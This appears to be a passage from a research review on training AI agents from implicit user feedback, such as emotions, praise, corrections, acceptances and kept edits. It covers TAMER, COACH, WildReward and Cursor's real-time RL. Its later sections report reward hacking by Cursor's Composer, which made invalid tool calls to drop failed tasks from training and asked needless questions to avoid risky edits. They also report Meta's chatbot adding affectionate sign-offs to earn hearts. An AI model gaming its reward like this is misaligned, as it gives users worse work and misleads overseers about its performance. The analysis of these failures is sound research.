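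Some recent training methods use emotion, though not necessarily a real user's reaction. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) has a simulated user respond to several possible replies, scores the resulting emotion as +1, 0 or −1, and rewards replies that score higher than the alternatives. *EchoChat* (2026) gives its reward model the user's actual audio to judge whether the reply suits the user's mood, not whether the user liked the reply. *SDiaReward* (2026) warns that a reward model trained on both noisy and studio recordings may learn to prefer clean audio over good conversation.

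### Where nonverbal signals go wrong

Timing is among the better-measured problems. In Robotaxi, frowns and nods typically began about 1.5 seconds after the event they seemed to refer to, but reactions overall fell anywhere from 2.8 seconds before an event to 3.6 seconds after it. Some come early because people wince when they can see a crash coming. The game player in Knierim and colleagues' study also spoke in anticipation of events as well as in reaction to them. When Cui and colleagues tried to train a network to rate every move, instead of only pickups and collisions, it did no better than predicting the average. They suspect this is because the face hardly changes from one move to the next, while the correct label can change completely.

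Many expressions have little to do with how well the agent is doing. Smiles were common in Robotaxi but didn't correlate strongly with good or bad events, although several earlier systems had treated them as praise. Those participants had nothing to do except watch the bus, whereas in ordinary use people also react to their phones, their children and their own thoughts, and the system has to work out which reactions concern the agent.

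The more serious problem may be that people often show no reaction. For *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (2025), Janssens, De Bock and colleagues recorded 240 conversations in which a robot explained recipes and deliberately interrupted, rambled, left things out or made irrelevant comments. After each exchange, users pressed a button to say whether they had noticed a mistake, and they reported one 27.2% of the time. The best video model scored 0.48 on a measure where 0.5 is chance. The same method could recognise obvious confusion, scoring 0.78 on short internet clips of visibly confused people. Human raters did no better with the robot conversations. Seventeen people watched 20 silent clips and were right 56% of the time, but they would have been right 70% of the time if they had always answered "no mistake".

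This is hard to reconcile with the robot arm's success, but the circumstances differed. Dropping a pipe disrupts the user's work, while an irrelevant comment about a recipe doesn't. Janssens and colleagues also note that their users probably expected mistakes and could report them with a button, which may have made facial expressions less necessary. And most earlier studies assumed that users had noticed the errors researchers staged.

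Several experiments have also found differences between individuals. In *Why the face?*, Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025) used a neck-mounted camera to film 25 people's faces as they watched videos of people and robots failing. Their detector worked better than one using OpenFace, and did especially well when it had training data from the person being tested. Knierim and colleagues measured each teacher's voice against that teacher's own baseline. Such calibration can correct for someone who always speaks loudly, but it has to be repeated. *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026) cites earlier findings that people's reactions change as they get used to a robot and as errors recur.

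Culture may also matter. Cui and colleagues warn that their network could misread people from groups missing from its training data. They couldn't test this because their participants were mostly students aged 18 to 28 at one university.

People may also perform for the camera or microphone. Knierim and colleagues encouraged this by telling teachers the agent would respond to how they spoke and asking them to talk as if to a two-year-old. In early pilots with an agent that followed a fixed path, teachers became less expressive. Someone who knows a robot learns from faces could pull a face to steer it. Cui and colleagues list this as a risk, particularly for robots that serve several people, but didn't measure it.

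## Inferring what the user wants from what the user does

An agent that detects a complaint or a frown still has to work out what the person wants. One approach is to treat every reaction as a choice among things the person could have said or done, and infer which goal would make that choice sensible. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) applied this idea to most of the kinds of feedback researchers had studied by then, including comparisons, demonstrations, instructions, praise and switching a robot off.

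### Feedback as a choice

To read a reaction this way, the agent needs a list of what the person could have done instead. It also has to translate each option into its own behaviour, because a goal assigns value to what the agent does, not to the person's words or button presses. Suppose a woman switches off a robot vacuum as it rolls towards a rug. Left alone, it would have crossed the rug; switched off, it stays where it is. She has therefore ranked standing still above crossing the rug, and the robot can use that ranking the next time it reaches a rug. A takeover can be read in the same way.

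People sometimes choose badly, so the agent should treat a good option as more probable than a bad one, but not as certain. If c is the option the person chose, g a possible goal and v_g(c) the value of that option under the goal, then

$$P(c\mid g)=\frac{\exp(\beta\,v_g(c))}{\sum_{c'}\exp(\beta\,v_g(c'))},$$

where the sum runs over all the options. The number β measures how reliably the person chooses well. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and at a very high β they almost always pick the best option. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that people's choices are on average within some margin of the best, and otherwise as random as possible. The agent then updates its belief about the goal with Bayes' rule, P(g | c) ∝ P(c | g) P(g).

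Take a booking agent that has proposed a flight. The user cares about either price or speed, and the agent considers the two equally likely. The user can say "cheaper" or "earlier", and a remark is worth 1 if it fits their goal and 0 if it doesn't. At β = 1, a user who cares about price says "cheaper" with probability e/(e + 1), or 73%, and "earlier" the other 27% of the time. One "cheaper" therefore makes the agent 73% sure that the goal is price. Its confidence grows if the user says it again:

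| Times the user has said "cheaper" | Belief in price at β = 1 | Belief in price at β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 95% |
| 2 | 88% | 99.8% |
| 3 | 95% | 99.99% |

Suppose the agent assumes β is 3 when it is really 1. After one "cheaper", it estimates a 1 in 20 chance of being wrong, but the true chance is more than 1 in 4. After two, it estimates about 1 in 400, but the true chance is about 1 in 8. If its designers let it book without asking once it is 95% sure, it will book after the first remark when it should have waited for the third. The opposite mistake is milder in this example, because an agent that assumes 1 when the truth is 3 only waits needlessly for two more remarks.

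The second remark adds no information if it has the same cause as the first, such as a misread fare. The same applies to repeated frowns at the Robotaxi bus.

An agent can also be wrong about which options the user has. If the user knows there is no earlier flight, "cheaper" is the only useful remark whatever their goal, so the agent should stay at 50%. A user who mainly wants to avoid leaving at five in the morning has no suitable remark in this model, so the agent will take anything they say as being about price or speed. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that guesses the options wrongly may infer the wrong goal, and they warn that a wrong model of the person could leave a robot with a worse goal than a designer would have written by hand. The model fails entirely for people who give false feedback on purpose, because they choose remarks that don't fit their goal.

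The formula lets an agent combine different kinds of feedback. If a user demonstrates a task, later corrects the robot and finally switches it off, the robot can multiply the three probabilities, each with its own β. It can also work out which kind of feedback would be most informative to ask for. In Jeon and colleagues' experiments, demonstrations were best early on, when the robot knew little, and comparisons were better later for fine-tuning. The kind of feedback a person volunteers can also be informative. Switching a robot off instead of correcting it suggests that the person didn't think a correction would be enough.

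### Praise as reward

Feedback like "cheaper" indicates a direction, but a bare "good" or "bad" doesn't, so the agent has to assume something about what the word measures. The simplest assumption is that "good" is a reward and that the agent should collect as many rewards as it can.

Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, found that people's feedback doesn't work as a reward for a learner to maximize. They asked 39 people to train a "school" of virtual dogs to follow a path to a house without entering the garden, on a grid of nine squares. Each dog took a single step, and the trainer responded with a slider that ran from a mild electric shock through scolding, nothing and praise to treats. Thirty-six trainers gave feedback that a reward-collecting dog could exploit by walking in loops and never entering the house.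 One such loop ran up the path, through the garden and back to the start. It earned an average total of 1.20, where the highest possible reward for a single step was 1, because the praise for steps along the path outweighed the punishment for entering the garden.

These trainers saw isolated steps by different dogs, so they never saw a dog go in circles. But *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (2020) cites work in which people tried to teach a similar path to programs that really did maximise reward. Those people failed, often because the programs learned to follow the loops.

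Ho and colleagues conclude that people use reward and punishment to signal which actions are right. Their evidence against reading this feedback as reward is stronger than their evidence for the signaling account. Fifteen of the 39 trainers rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones, as the signaling account predicts. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, and the other eight fell into smaller groups. People receiving feedback also seem to look for a message in it. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) reports that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it communicates something.

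### TAMER

TAMER avoids the loops by assuming that the trainer has already thought ahead. Someone who approves of where a Tetris piece lands has presumably considered how it will affect later pieces. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) therefore have the agent learn a function Ĥ(s, a), which predicts the feedback it would get for taking action a in situation s. The agent takes the action with the highest predicted feedback and doesn't add up future feedback, so it gains nothing by walking in circles.

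By the time a trainer reacts to an action, a fast agent has already taken others. TAMER therefore spreads the credit for a key press over recent steps, according to the probability that each one prompted it. Knox and Stone tested this on Mountain Car, where a simulated car must rock back and forth between two hills to build up speed. The car acts about every 150 milliseconds, and they assumed that any reaction delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely. If the trainer presses the key just as a step ends, that step gets no credit because nobody reacts that quickly. The step before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each. The agent compares the press with the feedback it predicted for this weighted mix of steps and adjusts its prediction. When there is no press, it changes nothing, since the trainer may have stopped paying attention.

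People could teach quickly this way. In Tetris, after two practice runs, nine trainers produced agents that cleared an average of 65.89 lines in their third game. The best programs that learned from the score alone eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but none had learned anything in its first 100 games. In Mountain Car, the four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other 15.

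TAMER relies on trainers to consider an action's later effects when they give feedback. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) points out that if people reward only the immediate result, TAMER will learn a bad policy. It would avoid any step that makes things worse now but better later. Knox and Stone suspected, without testing it, that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves, so the same action gets less praise over time.

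### COACH

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether feedback depends on what the agent is already doing. Participants trained a virtual dog to reach a goal as fast as possible without crossing green squares. The researchers told them beforehand that the dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and in the first two rounds it behaved accordingly. In the third round, every dog took the same route, which avoided the green squares but wasn't the shortest.

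Participants praised or criticized the same step depending on how the dog had behaved before. On a scale from −50 to 50, they gave the first step of the third round an average of +9.8 if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good.

MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that people's feedback resembles the action's advantage, measured against the agent's usual behavior rather than the perfect play that Knierim and colleagues used. This advantage is the return expected if the agent takes the action once and then behaves as usual, minus the return expected if it behaves as usual from the start. Suppose that crossing the green squares is worth 0, the slow route 6 and the shortest route 10. The slow route then has an advantage of +6 for a dog that always crosses the green squares, 0 for a dog that already takes the slow route and −4 for a dog that usually takes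 the shortest.

This fits the praise after bad behaviour and the blame after good behaviour, but not the blame trainers gave the "alright" dog, whose advantage should have been zero. They may have been impatient with a dog that kept taking the slow route. The experiment is good evidence that feedback depends on the agent's current behaviour, but weaker evidence that feedback equals the advantage.

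COACH, the algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this idea, uses the trainer's feedback f as if it were the advantage. After action a in situation s, it changes the policy's parameters θ by

$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\,f\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s),$$

where α sets the size of the step. Positive feedback makes the action more likely and negative feedback makes it less likely, in proportion to its strength. If the trainer stops praising a lesson the agent has learned, nothing changes.

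A test with a small wheeled robot shows how COACH differs from TAMER. The researchers first used TAMER to train the robot to stay still when it saw a ball, pressing the reward button many times in quick succession. They then trained it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still. They rewarded it once for this, and it moved forward. TAMER had learned to predict the large total from the rapid presses, so a single press lowered its estimate for staying still below its estimate for moving forward. Under COACH, any reward for staying still makes staying still more likely.

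COACH also learned all five behaviours the researchers tried on this robot, each in under two minutes, while TAMER learned three. The comparison was informal, and one of the researchers did the training, using strategies that COACH is meant to exploit. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) later extended COACH to Minecraft, where the agent had to learn from raw pixels.

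Jeon and colleagues fit praise and blame into their formula in a similar way. They treat "good" as choosing what the agent did over what the person expected it to do, and "bad" as the reverse. If β is 3 and an answer is worth 0.6, a user who expected an answer worth 0.3 would praise it 71% of the time, and a user who expected 0.9 would praise it only 29% of the time. A chatbot's approval rate could therefore stay flat while its answers improve, if users come to expect more of it, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues think they do.

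### People who teach and people who react

The dog trainers were teaching, unlike the people who watched Cui and colleagues' bus, who were only reacting. Teachers choose their actions partly to influence what a learner will conclude. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) illustrates this with a robot that watches a person walk to learn whether it may cross the grass.

Suppose that grass and pavement are equally convenient. If walking on the grass is allowed, someone who isn't thinking about the robot will still use the pavement half the time, while a teacher will always cross the grass to show that it's allowed. The robot sees the person take the pavement. If it started out undecided and assumes that the person wasn't teaching, it should now put the chance that grass is allowed at one in three. If it assumes that the person was teaching, it should rule that out, which would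 be a mistake if the person was just walking home.

Teachers also choose whether to give an instruction or describe what they care about. A user could tell the booking agent "take the 9:40" or "I care more about price than time". The simulations in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (2022) suggest that instructions work best when the speaker knows what situation the listener will face, and descriptions work best when the listener may face many different situations. A listener that takes this into account can infer both what the speaker values and how far ahead they are thinking. The researchers didn't test this on real speakers.

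An agent usually can't tell whether a user is teaching. Milli and Dragan prove that a literal robot, which assumes that nobody is teaching it, does at least as well with a teacher as a teacher-assuming robot does with someone who isn't teaching. The proof has three steps:

1. With a teacher, the robot that correctly assumes a teacher does at least as well as the literal robot.
2. The literal robot does at least as well with a teacher as with a non-teacher, because the teacher is trying to help it.
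3. With a non-teacher, the literal robot does at least as well as the teacher-assuming one, because its assumption is correct.

The literal robot therefore has the better worst case, but not necessarily the better average. Suppose it scores 50 with everyone, while the teacher-assuming robot scores 100 with teachers and 45 with non-teachers. These scores satisfy all three steps, but if half of users teach, the teacher-assuming robot averages 72.5.

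Milli and Dragan then checked the result against routes that 60 people had taken through small grids of coloured tiles in an earlier experiment by other researchers. The robots had to infer from these routes which of three colours were safe and which lost the player two points, so there were eight possible sets of rules. Some participants earned money only from their own moves. Others were also paid whatever a learner earned after watching them, and they tended to visit several safe colours and loop over safe tiles to show they were harmless.

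As the proof predicts, the literal robot did better with teachers than the teacher-assuming robot did with non-teachers. But even with people who were trying to teach, the teacher-assuming robot was slightly less accurate than the literal robot, though not significantly. It was more accurate than the literal robot with simulated teachers who followed the researchers' model exactly, so it lost this advantage because real teachers behave differently from the model.

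Part of the difference is that not everyone asked to teach actually teaches. The teaching model described behavior better than the non-teaching model for only 70.0% of them. When Milli and Dragan simulated that mixture, accuracy fell to 90% for the robot that assumes it is being taught and hardly changed for the literal robot. But 90% would still have beaten the literal robot, so real teachers must also differ from the model in ways the researchers didn't identify.

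Results from sixty people on a coloured grid are weak evidence about complaints to a chatbot. But users who don't know that an agent learns from them have no reason to teach it, so interpreting live feedback literally is a sensible default.

A more realistic model of the person doesn't necessarily help the agent infer what they want. Milli and Dragan tried one that mixed teaching with ordinary behaviour, and it predicted people's routes far better but didn't make the robot's inferences more accurate. They show with a small example that better predictions can even make inference worse. In a version of their example adapted to flight bookings, three users care about price and six about speed, but the agent believes that the two goals are equally common. One of the price users and two of the speed users ask, "Is there anything better?" With an accurate model of behaviour, in which a third of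 each group asks this, an agent that hears the question estimates a 50% chance that the user cares about speed. With an inaccurate model, in which a third of the price users but two thirds of the speed users ask it, the agent estimates 67%, which is correct because the model's error happens to cancel out the agent's mistaken belief about how common the goals are.

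## Turning reactions into rewards

An agent can learn from a reaction without working out the user's goal, provided that someone converts the reaction into a number and trains the agent to earn higher numbers. Take the developer who told her coding agent, "This is wrong. The dates are day first." Her message would go through seven steps:

1. The system logs her request, what the agent did, and what she typed next.
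2. A language model reads her message and labels it negative.
3. The system converts the label into a number, such as −1.
4. It attaches the number to something the agent did earlier, perhaps the whole attempt or perhaps only the line of code that read the dates.
5. Training makes that behaviour less likely in similar situations. One complaint has almost no effect, so the system pools it with many others.
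6. The developers run the new version on a set of test tasks to check that nothing else has got worse.
7. They release it, and users start reacting to the new version.

The third step discards most of what she said, since −1 contains nothing about dates. The fourth is partly guesswork, because the agent had opened a file, written a script, run it and reported success, and most of that was fine. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, says assigning credit is getting harder because a single attempt can now run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words).

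### Learning by rereading old sessions

In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024) ran this cycle repeatedly with a small model that was initially bad at its task, a game. A person and the model saw the same ten tangrams, abstract shapes that people tend to describe in very different ways. The person knew which three to five were targets and described them in writing, and the model selected or deselected shapes. They won if the model had exactly the targets selected within 20 turns.

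After each round of games, the original version of the player model, IDEFICS2-8B, went through the logs and labelled each of the player's actions based on what the person wrote afterwards, without access to the targets or the game's result. The prompt listed "no" and "undo" as typical negative words and defined moving on to the next stage as positive. The researchers expected the model to recognise annoyance even when it couldn't recognise a tangram, and it mostly did. When it labelled a reaction positive, human annotators called it negative less than 10% of the time.

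They compared three ways of training on the labels. The simplest was supervised fine-tuning on the actions with positive labels, ignoring the rest. Another was KTO, a method that learns from single replies marked as desirable or undesirable. The third was reinforcement learning with a reward R of 1 for positive, 0 for neutral and −0.1 for negative, using the update

$$\Delta\theta\;\propto\;c\,R\,\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(a\mid x).$$

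This is COACH's rule with a decoded label in place of the trainer's feedback, plus a correction factor c. For positive labels c is 1, and for negative labels it is the action's current probability divided by its probability when the model chose it, so that earlier probability has to be recorded. Without the correction, the push against an action would grow as the action became rarer, because log P falls without limit as P approaches zero. If an action's probability has dropped from 0.5 to 0.05, c is 0.1 and the push is a tenth as strong.

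Over four weeks, crowdworkers played 7,230 games containing 55,004 messages, at a cost of $11,180. Six versions of the system ran for three rounds, with about 330 games per version in each round, and the best one continued for another three. The best version was also the simplest. It used only two labels and trained only on positive ones. Its win rate rose from 31% to 82%, and the average game shortened from 8.9 turns to 6.7. People might have improved the results by learning how to talk to the model, so the researchers brought back the untrained version for the final round, where it won 33% of its games.

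Negative labels didn't help, and seemed to interfere with the model's learning. A "no" rules out one of many possible selections but doesn't show which one is right.

The 82% overstates how well the model understood individual messages, since players had up to 20 turns to correct it. By the end, the model made the same selection as a human annotator 53% of the time, up from 31%. Pairs of people won every game. The researchers also expect that training on one game weakened the model's other abilities.

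More importantly, the players knew the right answer and could see every selection, so they had little reason to approve of a wrong one. Kongsilp's service-desk customers couldn't see the outcome, and often thanked the agent after it had failed. The experiment is good evidence that the cycle works when users can see the outcome.

### Reward models trained on chat logs

Chen and colleagues could train only on actions that somebody had reacted to, but a reward model can score replies that no user has seen. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained two reward models on the WildChat conversations, starting from Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

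Peng and colleagues first had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, classify 10,000 follow-up messages, of which it labelled 82% neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. Jin and colleagues found more feedback in the same collection, probably because they also counted users who merely refined a request. For the full dataset, Peng and colleagues used five levels: rejection, correction, neutral, enthusiastic follow-up and clear satisfaction. They relabelled about 12,310 neutral cases as positive because the user had been pleased with a nearby answer on a similar subject, then dropped the remaining neutral ones. This left about 186,000 replies on a scale of 1 to 4.

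The reward model estimates three probabilities for each reply: that its level y is above 1, above 2 and above 3. Its score is

$$R(x)=1+\sum_{k=1}^{3}P(y>k\mid x).$$

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the reply scores 2.6.

The researchers also corrected 572 cases in which a user had complained about a justified refusal. These were about 0.3% of the data, but correcting them had a large effect on the smaller model. It raised the model's accuracy at preferring a refusal when the request was harmful from 28.5% to 90.4%, but lowered its accuracy at preferring a helpful answer when the request was harmless from 97.0% to 72.0%.

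On standard tests, the larger model's results were mixed. The table compares it with the best of eight conventional reward models on each test:

| Test | What the model has to prefer | WildReward, 8B | Best conventional model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | The better answer, on a broad mix of tasks | 86.0 | 95.1 |
| RM-Bench, hard level | The correct answer, despite misleading style or length | 69.7 | 62.8 |
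| PPE Correctness | The factually correct answer | 65.6 | 64.4 |
| PPE Human | The answer people preferred | 62.5 | 64.6 |
| JudgeBench | The correct answer to a difficult question | 66.0 | 70.2 |

The model trained on real users' reactions did best when a wrong answer looked more polished than the right one. Peng and colleagues suggest this is because users complain about long answers that are wrong. Oddly, the training didn't give the model an advantage at predicting which answer people prefer.

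They also tested it on 948 replies from held-out WildChat conversations, measuring how often it scored a well-received reply above a badly received one. It clearly beat the conventional models, but the test favoured it because the same labelling procedure produced the training and test data, and the researchers then removed complaints they considered matters of personal taste. Some labels may not reflect users' reactions at all, because the labelling prompt allowed gpt-oss-120b to mark a reply positive or negative on its own judgement when the user's message was unclear. Peng and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

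The scores were still useful for training. The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B write eight replies to each of about 20,000 prompts, paired the highest-scoring reply with the lowest, and trained the model on the pairs with DPO. The model's average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when a conventional reward model chose the pairs. When they generated the pairs in advance instead of during training, the average reached only 58.6. This supports on-policy training, although the advance version also had only four replies to choose from. OpenClaw-RL, another 2026 system, has a language model score each reply based on what came next.

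### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor applies the whole cycle to paying customers. It started with Tab, a feature that predicts a programmer's next edit and inserts it if the programmer presses the Tab key. In Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, the illustrative reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, showing a suggestion earns on average

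$$0.75\,p-0.25\,(1-p)=p-0.25,$$

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The reward Cursor actually used was more complicated.

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the second figure is a relative increase, programmers accepted about 1% more suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The main benefit was that bad suggestions interrupted them less often, because the model had learned when to show nothing.

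*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor extended the approach to Composer, its coding agent. Composer learns mainly in simulated coding sessions, but users are much harder to simulate than computers. Cursor therefore also collects billions of tokens from real sessions with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards and updates all the model's weights. It then runs its test suites on the new version and releases it if there are no significant regressions. The cycle takes about five hours.

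The main test suite is CursorBench, built from coding sessions by Cursor's own engineers. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) lists separate tests of how the agent handles ambiguous requests, interruptions, and questions that don't call for any change to the code. Passing all these tests before each release doesn't rule out a gradual decline. A 0.5% drop in some ability from one version to the next might not count as a significant regression, but if it happened with every release, at one release every five hours, the decline would reach about 15% in a week.

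The short cycle keeps the data on-policy, or nearly so. Jain explains that the standard policy-gradient calculation is valid only for actions sampled from the policy being updated. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on old data would be more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Even with on-policy data, they say, the signal is so noisy that they need large batches to make progress.

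Cursor reports an A/B test that gave different users different versions of Composer 1.5 behind Auto, the setting that lets Cursor choose the model. Edits that persisted in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency fell by 10.3%. These are the company's own figures. The post doesn't give their uncertainty, the number of users or the length of the test, or say whether the percentages are relative.

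Effects this small take a lot of data to detect. If the changes are relative and 20% of follow-ups were dissatisfied before, the new rate would be about 19.4%. An 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% threshold would require roughly 65,000 messages per version. Cursor probably has that many, so the improvement may well be real. Some of it could come from faster responses, since people who wait less may also complain less.

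### Broken tool calls and unnecessary questions

Composer also found two ways to avoid bad rewards without doing better work. Both came from gaps in how Cursor counted reactions.

An agent reads files and runs commands by making *tool calls*, short instructions in a fixed format. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid tool calls, presumably because they looked useless. Its model, Composer, learned to make an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task, which removed the example from the training data, along with any complaint from the user.

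Training can produce this behaviour without Composer choosing it deliberately, as Jackson and colleagues describe it doing. When training makes failed attempts less likely, other behaviour must become more likely. Suppose that on hard tasks an agent makes a real attempt 98% of the time and a broken tool call 2% of the time. If each round of penalties halves the weight of real attempts and leaves the weight of broken calls unchanged, broken calls will make up about 40% of its behaviour after five rounds, although no one rewarded them. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples.

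In the other failure, Composer began to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, so a bad edit could lower its reward but a question couldn't. This resembles Tab's option of showing nothing, except that Cursor had set the value of that option on purpose. Composer's reward contained nothing that would eventually make asking another question worse than attempting the edit. Jackson and colleagues say the rate of editing would have dropped steeply if nothing had been changed.

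It was also harder to fix, because Cursor wants Composer to ask questions when a request is ambiguous. The company therefore couldn't simply penalise questions the way it penalised broken calls. It changed the reward until the editing rate stabilised, but didn't describe the change in its post.

This failure could have improved one of the figures in the A/B test. Suppose 60 of 100 requests are easy and users keep 90% of the edits, while the other 40 are risky and users keep half. An agent that attempts every request has 74% of its edits kept. An agent that asks a question on every risky request has 90% kept, but produces only 54 useful edits instead of 74. There is no sign that this explains the 2.28%, but the share of edits that persist means little without the number of edits attempted.

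### Whether real users expose bad rewards

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more opportunities to exploit its reward, but argue that exploiting it is also harder. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users want their work done, so if the reward captures what they want, then by definition a higher reward means a better model. That condition is in doubt, though, because a reward that fully captured what users want couldn't be exploited.

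Cursor's own examples offer limited support. Users must have noticed when a broken tool call left their task unfinished, but the system discarded those examples, and the post doesn't say who discovered the problem. Cursor caught the unnecessary questions through monitoring, and its chart tracks the percentage of responses with edits, which measures the agent's behavior rather than how users feel about it.

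Meta's experience is less encouraging. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would react to a message with a heart. They then used it, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, to train new versions of the chatbot. In an A/B test with at least a million prompts per version, hearts rose by 9.7% when the new reward had a small weight and by 28% when it had a larger one. But too much weight on hearts taught the model to add endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!", because people often use a heart to close a conversation. Users' reactions didn't reveal this problem, and may have reinforced it if users responded to the goodbyes with hearts.

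Some of a model's tricks can also be spotted in simulation. While training Composer 2 in simulated sessions, Cursor noticed the model writing long trains of thought into code comments, or using only the terminal, and added rewards to discourage this. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it used "agentic monitoring tools" to find later cases of reward hacking on synthetic tasks.

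No one has compared detection rates for live and simulated training, so Cursor's claim is untested. It seems most plausible for failures that annoy users immediately, and only if the developers keep a record of complaints separate from the reward. It is weakest for behaviour that users like or don't notice.

### What silence, acceptance and a kept edit show

Users say nothing about most of what an agent does, and there is no agreed way for a system to count that silence. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, an open-source imitation of Cursor's Tab training, uses a time limit.

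| System | What the user does | How the system counts it |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Moves on to the next stage | As approval |
| Chen and colleagues | Sends nothing more | Not at all |
| Peng and colleagues | Asks something unrelated | Usually not at all |
| Han and colleagues | Doesn't add a heart | As 0, the opposite of a heart |
| RLinf | Doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds | As a rejection |

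Each choice introduces its own error. Moving on was good evidence of success in the tangram game, where the player could see the selection, but a chatbot user may move on because the answer was hopeless. Leaving out the last action loses the answer that finally solved the problem. RLinf logs a suggestion as rejected if a programmer spends 11 seconds reading it before accepting it.

Meta's choice looks the strangest, because only about 0.1% of messages get a heart and most of the rest can't have been bad. This matters less if the aim is only to predict hearts. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts. But the score measures how likely people are to react warmly, and a correct answer about tax law may never get a heart.

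Acceptance is more informative than silence, but a programmer who presses Tab to accept a suggestion has usually not run the code yet. She may accept a line that is nearly right because correcting it is quicker than typing it, and the log records the same success as for a perfect one. Training on acceptance therefore favours suggestions that look right at a glance or are quick to fix.

A kept edit is better evidence because it has survived longer, but it shows only that nobody has removed the code yet. If the developer with the spreadsheet hadn't opened the result, she would have kept a script that turned 3 April into 4 March, perhaps until someone queried a monthly report. She might also delete a good script because she needed it only once. The roughly 30% of agent-written lines that developers deleted in Baumann and colleagues' data must include both faulty code and good code that was no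 longer needed.

Waiting longer before counting an edit as kept would make that signal more reliable, but the data would be less on-policy. Jackson and colleagues say Composer currently gets a user's response within an hour of suggesting an edit, which suits a five-hour update cycle. If a bug took three weeks to surface, Cursor would have replaced the model perhaps a hundred times by then. The company expects agents to work alone for longer, so that users respond less often but judge a finished piece of work. Each reaction would then be more meaningful, but its credit or blame would have to be divided among more steps.

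## Turning the words of a correction into training targets

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *OpenClaw-RL* for training on the content of a correction as well as on a score. Their example is "You should have checked the file first", which identifies a step the agent left out and where it belonged, information that a score of −1 omits. Jin and colleagues train on the content of corrections by having the model rewrite its answer, and Kleine Buening and colleagues by having it reassess the old answer in light of the user's reply.

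### Rewriting the answer

Jin and colleagues start from the messages in which a WildChat user stayed with the same task but wanted something different, about a quarter of all user messages. They turn each one into a preference pair:

1. A language model reads the user's past messages and lists up to five preferences, such as a liking for statistics. The researchers call this summary a *persona*.
2. The model revises its answer in light of the follow-up. Its instructions are to keep the answer about the same length unless the user asked for more, to follow safety guidelines whatever the user suggests, and not to mention the feedback.
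3. Athene-RM-8B, a ready-made reward model, scores both versions with the persona in view. The system discards any rewrite that scores lower than the original.
4. Further filters remove pairs in which the original was short or scored very badly, or in which the rewrite scored far higher. The researchers treat short answers and large gaps as signs of an unclear request, although the limit on the gap may also remove the corrections that helped most.
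5. The rewrite becomes the better answer in the pair and the original the worse one.

Training then uses the DPO loss with the persona p added to the context, so π(y | x) becomes π(y | x, p) throughout. The context x ends before the user's complaint, so the model learns to give on its first attempt an answer it would otherwise have given only after the complaint.

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on conversations from 1,268 users. The logged answers came from ChatGPT, so the researchers kept only the users' messages and had Llama write new answers. This brings the data closer to on-policy, but the users were complaining about ChatGPT's answers, so "make it longer" may now follow a Llama answer that was long enough.

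To test the result, they took 100 users' last five conversations and had o3, an OpenAI model, compare each new answer with the one ChatGPT had originally given. The table shows how often o3 preferred the new answer:

| Training | Without a persona in the prompt | With a persona in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 31.3% |
| Rewrites made without the old answer or the feedback | 46.3% | 47.3% |
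| Rewrites guided by the feedback | 52.0% | 54.9% |

Most of the improvement didn't depend on the user's words. Without the persona, training on feedback-guided rewrites gained 19.5 points, and training on rewrites made from scratch, without the feedback, gained 13.8. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard test of single requests, the model scored 20.9 before training, 35.2 after training with feedback-guided rewrites and 34.7 with rewrites from scratch. The feedback helped more on conversations with real users, where the model could use what a particular person wanted.

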